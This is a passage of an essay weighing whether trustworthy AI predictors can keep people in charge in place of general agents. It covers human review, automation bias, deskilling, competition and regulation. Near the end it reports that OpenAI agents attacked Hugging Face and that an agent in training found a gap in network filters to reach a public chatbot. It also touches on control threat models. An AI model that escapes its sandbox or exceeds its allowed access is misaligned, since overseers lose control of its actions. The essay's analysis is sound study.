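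Anthropic argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions by themselves, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*. The Pentagon replied that a private company shouldn't dictate how the military operates. Neither argument shows whether any military task needs an autonomous weapon. The armed forces were already using Claude without autonomous weapons. In March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a report that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support the bombing of Iran.

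The courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate ban issued under a different law. AP's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to refuse necessary work. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that a rehearing was likely.

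The majority's reasoning could also apply to a trustworthy predictor. Its guardrail would refuse some requests, and a government that sees any built-in refusal as a security risk may insist on a version without the guardrail. Officials could still choose to use that version only for advice, but the supplier could no longer stop them from connecting it to a weapon.

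## Can people go on judging advice they cannot check?

Having a person decide whether to act on a predictor's advice about a weapon, a dam gate or an operation makes sense only if she contributes something. She can catch the predictor's errors, choose between outcomes by her own values, and bear responsibility for what happens. As the predictor improves, it makes fewer errors, and those that remain are harder for her to notice. Better predictions don't determine which outcome she should prefer or who is responsible for the result.

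Catching errors matters less with a trustworthy predictor than with today's agents. People check an agent's work partly because it might be deceiving them, and an honest predictor wouldn't do that, although it could still make mistakes.

### When review pays

Suppose a scaffold turns the predictor's answers into 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. She stops 9 errors but also blocks about 50 good actions. Her review is worthwhile only if a wrong action costs more than about 5.5 times as much as a blocked good one. If a fraction $p$ of the recommendations are wrong, and she rejects a fraction $s$ of the wrong ones and $f$ of the right ones, the general condition is

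$$\frac{\text{cost of a wrong action}}{\text{cost of a blocked good action}} > \frac{f\,(1-p)}{s\,p}$$

If the predictor improves until only 1 recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, the ratio has to exceed about 56. That assumes the reviewer still catches 90% of the wrong recommendations, which is unlikely, because a better predictor no longer makes the obvious errors. If she catches only 30% of them, the ratio has to exceed about 167.

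Some decisions meet even that condition. Removing the wrong kidney is far worse than postponing an operation by a day while a colleague rechecks the scans. But if following a wrong delivery route and rejecting a good one each waste 20 minutes, review does more harm than good even when 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong.

Calibrated probabilities can make review much more efficient by showing where errors are likely. Suppose that 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations are among the 100 with the least certain predictions, and the reviewer looks only at those 100. She stops about 7 errors and blocks fewer than 5 good actions, so her review does more good than harm even if blocking a good action is as bad as letting an error through. She misses the two errors that came with confident predictions, which may be the worst ones.

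She may also know things the predictor doesn't, such as that the farmer below the dam moved her cows into the low field this morning. This knowledge is much more useful if she includes it in the question than if she uses it to veto the recommendation afterwards, because the scaffold could then find a better plan that takes the cows into account.

### How well people judge advice

Experiments suggest that people often make good advice worse when they make the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by about 0.23.

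The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat them by 0.46. When the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate the pattern with one research team's experiments. At recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

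In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) studied generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. They combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain. But the two analyses agree on the main point, even though they cover almost entirely different studies.

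Doctors show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. According to a summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

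These experiments count correct answers, so they measure only how well people catch errors. A trustworthy predictor would be better than its users at most forecasts, as the AI was with the hotel reviews. On those forecasts, people would probably be more accurate if they accepted its probabilities than if they adjusted them.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two results: people follow incorrect advice, and they miss problems the system didn't flag.

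Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* with 1,372 people and adapted versions of puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to give wrong answers on some puzzles. According to a blog post, *From cognitive load to cognitive surrender* (2026), accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong. Participants accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7%, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*. Shaw and Nave also varied time pressure and incentives, and wrong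 answers lowered accuracy in every condition.

Anyone can check these puzzles with a minute's thought, so the participants missed errors mainly because they didn't check. If the reviewer of the 1,000 recommendations caught 19.7% of the errors instead of 90%, a wrong action would have to do about 25 times as much harm as a blocked good one for review to be worthwhile. A professional reviewer would probably do better than volunteers solving puzzles, but she would also see far fewer errors, which makes it harder to stay alert.

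Wrong advice can mislead experts too. A review article, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, who were much less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

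People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, saw advice that contradicted it, and could change their minds. One group switched to wrong recommendations at a rate of 9.0%, and the other at 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct recommendations more often than they accepted wrong ones. Reviewers can therefore do real harm by blocking good actions.

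Over-reliance doesn't always show up in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot used when patients were referred to specialists. The researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, but they couldn't distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't. The doctors may have been thinking independently, or they may have ignored the chatbot.

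### Losing the skill to check

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic statement of the argument that automation erodes the skills people need to supervise it. Bainbridge argued that designers of industrial plants automate whatever they can and leave operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who rarely control the plant lose the ability to do so, and they have to take over in unusual conditions that demand the most skill. People also can't stay attentive for long when almost nothing happens. If the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell whether a particular decision is right. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

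The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that began using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It includes 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards, on days when the AI was off.

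The drop might not be a loss of skill. The clinics carried out 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, counting those with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Tired or hurried doctors could miss more adenomas. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified no other direct evidence of deskilling.

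A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, these doctors' rates before and after the AI period were about the same. The experienced doctors' rates hardly changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

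The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and his co-authors suggest that any loss may be temporary. However, several of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

Chess shows what happens over a longer period when the machine keeps improving. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. In Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players let programs do most of the playing and chose between their suggestions, and those choices still helped a great deal. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves.

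The rules of chess define winning, so a player's job is almost entirely to find good moves. Once the program finds better ones, she has no other role. The dam operator still has a role, because nobody has settled how to weigh flooded fields against a town without water.

### Can people keep their checks useful?

Explanations let a reviewer check part of an answer when she can't check all of it. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the Scientist AI can return the statements it used to reach a probability, much like the outline of a proof, and a user can ask how likely each one is. Suppose an engineer asks why the AI gives a bridge a 95% chance of surviving a flood. She can't redo the calculation, but she notices that it uses a soil survey done before a contractor dug a trench beside the foundations. She adds the trench to the question, and the probability falls to 70%.

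The evidence on explanations is mixed. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that explained itself, but the experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Some of the disagreement may come from how easy the answers were to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. That is often true of a mathematical proof, but usually not of a forecast of next year's harvest.

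Asking people to decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. An organisation can then measure over-reliance by counting the cases in which wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, recommends. This method works only as long as reviewers can form a reasonable judgement of their own.

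A second copy of the predictor is easy to run as a check, but it gives the same answer to the same question, mistakes included. It can still help if people ask the question differently. For example, the probabilities that a bridge will survive a flood and that it will fail should add up to 100%, and anyone can check that without knowing engineering, although consistent answers can still be wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) and found contradictions even in the judgements of a chess program far stronger than any person.

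A predictor from a different developer, trained on different data, would be a better check. If each were wrong 1% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 questions. If the second repeated 60% of the first one's errors, both would be wrong 60 times in 10,000. *AutoAnalysis*, which used a model from another family to audit its AI agents, warns that models from different families may still make similar errors.

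People can also judge the predictor by its record, which doesn't require them to understand any single answer. Of 1,000 independent events that it gave a 90% chance, about 900 should happen, and chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 20 or so. If only 850 happen, something is wrong. Most people already judge weather forecasts this way. This method works less well for events that have never occurred, such as the collapse of a new type of dam, because there is no record.

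Training and regular work without AI could slow the loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors trained with AI later did better colonoscopies without it, but the study included only six doctors. The Norwegian results suggest that doctors who take a break from AI perform about as well as before, though the trial didn't test regular rotation.

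If the less experienced Norwegian doctors practiced by working without AI one day in five, they would miss polyps in about 1.5 more patients out of every 100. Practice also preserves only skills that people already have, so it can keep a doctor good at finding polyps but can't teach her to check a forecast that no person could have made.

The most promising reply is to reserve review for choices that people can't undo. A wrong action in these cases does far more harm than a delay, and a reviewer who sees five a week has time to ask questions, consult colleagues and wait for more evidence. The experiments described above don't test this proposal, because they compare people with and without advice, not different ways of selecting cases, so the argument for it rests mostly on arithmetic. Organisations would also have to watch for reversible steps that add up to an irreversible one. For example,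 a hospital can close its laboratory one test at a time, until nobody on the staff knows how to run it.

None of this shows that the hospital needs a general agent. If a reviewer adds nothing to a routine decision, people can approve the rule in advance and let a simple program apply it.

### What probabilities leave open

Even a perfect forecast doesn't tell people which outcome to prefer. Suppose a patient has cancer of the larynx. Surgery gives her a 60% chance of being alive in three years but takes away her natural voice. Radiotherapy preserves her voice but gives her only a 40% chance. If she values life without her voice at a fraction $v$ of life with it, surgery is better for her when

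$$0.6\,v > 0.4$$

or when $v$ is more than about 0.67. A better predictor might correct the chances to 62% and 37%, which would lower the threshold to about 0.60. It wouldn't change $v$. In *Speech and Survival* (1981), McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker put a choice like this to 37 healthy volunteers, and about a fifth would have accepted a lower chance of survival to keep their voices. Neither group was making a mistake that a reviewer could catch.

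Bengio's plan leaves such choices to people. When asked after a talk who defines right and wrong, Bengio said that this should be a social choice, "hopefully in a democracy" (*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, 2025).

However, a good enough predictor could also forecast values. The patient might ask which treatment she would approve of after a year of careful thought, and the answer might be surgery, with 85% probability. This is a factual question, and an honest answer would be useful. Relatives already make such predictions for patients who can't speak for themselves. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled the research on this in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006) and found that relatives guessed the patient's wishes correctly 68% of the time. When the patient is unconscious, a predictor that was right 85% of the time would do considerably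 better.

When she can decide for herself, the forecast depends on what kind of reflection she means. She might have an 85% chance of choosing surgery if she spent the year talking to people who had lost their voices, but a 45% chance if she spent it reading to her grandchildren. Both forecasts could be correct, and someone has to decide which one should guide her. She could ask the predictor which kind of reflection she would approve of after reflecting, but that answer would also depend on how she reflected.

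Peter Railton proposed a similar idea in 1986, that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed and rational. Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that someone who had truly absorbed what all her possible lives would be like might change so much that her preferences would no longer have authority over the person she had been.

Forecasts of approval also don't settle conflicts between people. After a year's thought, the residents of the town might still want the dam's gates open, and the farmer might still want them closed. The predictor could predict how strongly each side would feel and which compromises both would accept. It couldn't determine how much weight each side should get unless somebody had chosen a rule for that.

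The forecasts would still reduce the number of choices people have to make. If a patient has agreed with every forecast about her meals for a year, she can reasonably let a program order her food and change her mind whenever she likes. Giving a program the general goal of maximising her predicted approval would be riskier. Like any search over many plans, it would tend to choose plans that the predictor wrongly expects her to approve of, and it might also choose plans that win her approval by changing what she wants.

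### Who answers for the result?

A person responsible for a decision has to explain it and compensate those it harmed, and may lose her job or go to prison. A predictor, however accurate, can do none of this in any useful sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, so accountability may also make people more careful.

But holding someone responsible is unfair, and probably not very effective, when they had no real chance to prevent the harm. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A doctor who approves 300 recommendations a day without being able to check them and the dam operator who presses the button whenever it lights up are both in this position.

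As predictors improve, responsibility should therefore move towards the people who decide how to use them. A hospital's managers choose which questions to ask the predictor, which cases a doctor must review, and when to stop relying on it. The water board chooses how much flooded farmland it will accept to protect the town. If opening the gate ruins a harvest, the board members can explain at a public inquiry why they set the threshold at 20%, and voters who disagree can replace them.

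## Would cost and competition push people out of the loop?

A water board can keep setting its own thresholds for as long as voters want it to, because nobody competes with it to run the dam. But if a company's rival lets an agent make its decisions and then sells the same product sooner or for less, the company may have to do the same or close, even though its staff could have done all the work with a predictor. People might therefore be able to manage without general agents in any given year, but competition would eventually push them to use agents.

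Gwern expects cost and competition to push people out of the loop. Besides claiming that acting makes an AI more intelligent, he argues that people want results, and that advice is only a substitute. A driver using Google Maps would rather get to her destination without driving, and an investor wants money rather than an excellent tip about which share to hold for a few microseconds. So a firm that sells results will attract customers from one that sells advice. YouTube, for example, used to have a system that predicted which video someone would watch next, but replaced it with one trained by reinforcement learning.

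As AI improves, removing the person saves more and more time. Gwern therefore thinks a firm may replace people with an agent that is worse than they are in many respects if it is much faster or cheaper.

### What one slow step costs

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, worked out in 1967 how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. The same arithmetic applies to any job that people share with machines. Suppose the whole job used to take one unit of time. AI now does a share $p$ of it $s$ times faster, and people do the rest at the old pace. The job takes $(1-p) + p/s$, so the speed-up is

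$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If people keep 10% of a job and an AI does the rest 20 times faster, the whole job runs 6.9 times faster. It would run 20 times faster if an agent did all of it. Even if the AI did its 90% instantly, the job would run only 10 times faster while people kept their 10%.

Dividing the agent's speed-up by the other one shows how far ahead the agent is:

$$s(1-p) + p$$

At $s = 20$ the agent is 2.9 times as fast as the process with people in it, and at $s = 200$ it is 20.9 times as fast. A rule that keeps people in the process therefore slows the work by a larger factor as AI improves, and breaking the rule becomes more tempting.

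People can reduce the gap in two ways. If the predictor's advice lets them do their 10% in half the time, the whole job runs 10.5 times faster instead of 6.9. If they keep only 1% of the work, perhaps by reviewing only irreversible choices, the job runs 16.8 times faster.

Amdahl's law limits agents too. Suppose a drug study takes 100 days: 10 for people to make decisions, 30 for them to analyze data, and 60 for laboratory tests that take the same time whether people or an agent run the study. Making the analysis 20 times faster would cut the study to 71.5 days. An agent that also made the decisions 20 times faster would cut it to 62 days, a much smaller advantage than in software or finance.

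The law also describes how long one job takes, not how many jobs a company can finish. A company can run more jobs at once by hiring more people, but it has to pay them. If the old process cost $100 and the cost of the AI's work fell in proportion to the time it took, the process would cost $14.50 with people in it and $5 with an agent alone. Customers would notice that difference in the price of a translation. But if the process were design work that used to make up 5% of a car's price, the difference would be about half a percent of that price.

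### Reviewers at one software company

Software development is the best place to look for evidence, because AI already writes a lot of code that people are supposed to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

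The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. He and colleagues attribute a speed-up of about 1.5 times to the AI tools, after allowing for changes that affected the whole company. That figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

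The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI program reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment, and the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote something fell from about 39% to 21%.

The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by roughly two-thirds because there were so many more pull requests, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by having more work bypass human review, not by getting reviewers to work faster. Human review was a bottleneck there. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same developer.

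The effect on quality is less clear. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Their measures would miss defects nobody had noticed yet, and code that works now but will be hard to maintain in three years. Much of the old review may have added little, as in the cases where a reviewer blocks more good actions than bad ones, or the problems may appear later.

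Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change, show a similar tendency. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that when a person and an AI wrote a pull request together, the project usually closed it without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got these requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did, which is the reverse of the usual pattern for human work.

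None of this required a general agent, because the reviewing programs only comment on code and the programs that write code can run on a sealed computer.

### More code, few more releases

If human review holds back the whole process, much faster coding should produce only slightly more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found this pattern in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The full range of AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

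The 180% rise in commits includes agents that work alone for long periods. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary for the business school MIT Sloan, Eastwood explains that the researchers didn't estimate those agents' effect on releases, because the agents can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, which is a fairer comparison with the 30% rise in releases.

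Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with fresh effort, mostly from people. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, written $\sigma$, at 0.25. Any value below 1 means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. Suppose that a 1% increase in the previous stage's output initially raises this stage's output by $\theta$ percent. If the previous stage's output then grows without limit while people's effort stays the same, this stage's output grows by a factor of at most

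$$(1-\theta)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\theta = 0.5$, the limit is 1.26, so even infinite code would raise output by only 26%. At $\theta = 0.9$ the limit is 2.15. The limit under Amdahl's law is higher because the calculation assumes that people who used to write code spend the time they save on reviewing it. Companies can shift work this way, and Demirer recommends moving staff to the later stages.

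Removing people from those stages might not help much either. In the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps didn't. Either the extra apps were poor or customers hadn't found them yet, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data. An agent that released twice as many apps would face the same shortage of interested customers.

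*The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey report by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), found that 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Even in IT departments, where agents had spread furthest, only 12% of respondents reported scaling them.

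ITPro reports that 37% of respondents to the same survey attributed some effect on earnings to AI, the same share as the year before. If agents already gave companies a decisive advantage, that share would probably have grown as companies used them more. ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* reports that the most successful companies in the survey were also more likely to build human checks into their AI processes. This shows that companies can keep the checks and still do well, though the checks may not have caused the success, since better-run companies may do more of everything. All these answers come from managers describing their own firms, and agents may improve a great deal before the next survey.

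### When an advantage becomes a need

A company that loses its customers to a rival run by an AI agent needs an agent of its own to survive. Its customers don't need it to have one, because they can buy the product from the rival. If a law kept people in charge at both companies, customers could still buy the product, at a higher price. This kind of competition makes each company need an agent, but only until the same rule binds all of them.

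Rules that keep people in the loop are harder to enforce on foreign companies. A country can refuse to import a machine that lacks a responsible engineer's signature, but it can't easily tell whether people or agents made the decisions behind software written abroad. Governments would have to inspect foreign companies, agree on common rules with other countries, or accept that some industries will move abroad.

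Rivalry between states is harder to escape, because no authority stands above them. The military need for general agents arises once an enemy has put one in charge of its forces, but a rival's economic advantage could also create a need for them more slowly. If two countries' economies start at the same size, and one grows by 5% a year with general agents while the other grows by 3% without them, the first is 78% larger after 30 years. The first country can then afford a much larger army. The second might be content with its standard of living and still feel unable to go on without agents.

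The number of decisions might also outgrow the number of people available to review them. Suppose a company makes 1,000 consequential decisions a week and ten people review 100 each. If the number of decisions doubles every year, the company will make 32,000 a week after five years, and the ten reviewers will be able to review only about 3% of them. After ten years, with about a million decisions a week, it would need more than 10,000 reviewers.

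It doesn't need to hire them all. If people approve rules in advance that cover 99% of the decisions, and the predictor picks out the cases that fit no rule, about 100 reviewers can handle the rest. The organisation would need a general agent only if a large share of the decisions were too varied for rules and too urgent to wait for a reviewer. Much of the growth in decisions would also come from AI itself, as it did at the software company, and an organisation that can't supervise a million decisions a week can choose to make fewer.

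### Signatures, licences and liability

Laws already keep people in jobs that machines could partly do. Airliners must have two pilots even though autopilots do most of the flying. Airlines would save money with one, but the rule binds their competitors too. In 2025 the European Union's aviation safety agency concluded that nobody could yet show that having one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests would be as safe as having two. Gwern doubts that human pilots make flying safer on balance, since human error now causes most accidents. Even if he is right, the rule shows that a requirement to keep people in a job can survive for decades in a very competitive industry. For more than 70 years New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own petrol tanks, so such a requirement can also last when hardly anyone elsewhere thinks it is needed.

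A required signature doesn't guarantee that anyone thinks before signing. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months using an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A 1.2-second review by a licensed doctor would do as little to protect patients as the dam operator's approval does to protect the town.

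Courts can treat a decision as automated even when a person signs off on it. In 2023 the EU's highest court considered a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay loans and sold the figures to banks. EU law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the number was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a trustworthy predictor whose users always follow its answers. A regulator could then require evidence of real review, such as a minimum time per case or a record of how often reviewers disagree with the predictor.

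Liability instead changes the cost of removing people. Suppose that removing a reviewer saves a company $20 per decision but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $100 per decision, so a company that has to pay for it will keep the reviewer. If the added chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected damage is $10 and the company will remove the reviewer. This is sensible when the estimates are right, and a trustworthy predictor would improve them.

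Liability works badly when a disaster does more damage than the company can pay for. A firm with $50 million that causes $10 billion of damage can't pay the other $9.95 billion, so it has little reason to care about it. Compulsory insurance would help, because insurers would charge more for riskier activities, but no insurer could cover the damage from a rogue superintelligence either. Liability also favours the agent wherever people make more mistakes than it does. It can therefore give companies a reason to keep human reviewers only where they are useful.

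### Agreements to do without general agents

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a stricter approach. He leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and he thinks the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, and a predictor can be general and intelligent without being autonomous. Aguirre would allow systems with one or two of these properties and stop companies from building systems with all three, at least until someone can show how to control them.

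Aguirre would enforce this partly by limiting computing power, with a cap of $10^{27}$ operations for training a model and another on how fast it can run. Developers of systems that combine the three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Safer tools would face lighter rules. Because training methods keep improving, governments would have to keep lowering the cap to limit models to the same level of ability.

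Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the same institute, argues that countries would accept such limits out of self-interest. In a 2024 essay he argued that a country that wins a race to build an uncontrollable agent gains nothing, because the agent ends up in charge. He concluded that each government would ban such agents at home to protect itself, then press other governments to do the same. He wants countries to compete instead to build the best tools, such as AI that helps cure diseases, and thinks tools can provide most of what people hope to get from general AI.

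Whether Tegmark is right depends on how likely governments think they are to keep control. Suppose a general agent would bring a country $1 trillion, and losing control of it would cost the country $100 trillion. Building the agent is then worthwhile if the chance of losing control is below 1%. A government that puts the chance at 0.1% has a reason to cheat on a ban, while one that puts it at 5% does not. A predictor that both governments trusted could bring their estimates together, but a prediction of 0.1% would weaken the ban by giving both a reason to cheat.

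Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for restraint in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Slower development would give people more time to test agents and write rules for them, but it wouldn't keep people in charge of carrying out decisions. Both companies also earn much of their income from agents.

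Politics may also be too slow. In his earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. He notes that four years ago AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the big AI companies. A rule that takes five years to negotiate might arrive after companies have reorganised their work around agents and dismissed the people who could have replaced those agents.

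### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its work on agents. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also stopped its leading models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research clusters until it had built a safer way to do so. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety work.

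The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and had tested the system further. It also said it would not resume training the model involved.

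The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, but announced this only on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the incident itself. OpenAI decided on the wider pause after the incident, so that pause was probably shorter. The company said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its models, which suggests that customers could use its products throughout the pause.

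OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the cost of the September pause. It said the stricter security it introduced in August had caused "significant costs and delays" to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Monitoring the models adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

A leading company can therefore stop for a week or two without an obvious disaster for its business, but that is weak evidence that it could stop for good. At the rate AISI estimated in February for hacking tasks, a rival that carried on for eleven days would have AI that could complete tasks about 5% longer than before. After a year, the tasks could be almost six times as long. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. In a pilot review earlier in the year, outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research,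 another AI safety group, had found several weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

The company used more agents to end the pause. It had teams of them try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. People with a predictor might have found the same flaws by asking about one component at a time, but probably not in eleven days.

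### The price of restraint

People would lose much more from a permanent ban on general agents than from a short pause. Some of that loss would come from small tasks. If general agents saved 100 million adults two hours of paperwork each per week, they would save 10.4 billion hours a year, the work of about 5 million full-time employees. A predictor can tell someone how to appeal a rejected insurance claim, but that person still has to write the letters and wait on the phone. Narrow programs could handle the standard forms, but not every unusual reply.

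Advice is least useful to people who can't act on it. A man with early dementia may not be able to follow good instructions about his pension. A relative or social worker could act for him, so he doesn't strictly need an AI agent, but many people in his position have neither. If a government bans general agents without paying for more social workers, it leaves those people worse off. A ban would also hurt patients who would benefit from faster medical research and poor countries that would have to wait longer to become rich.

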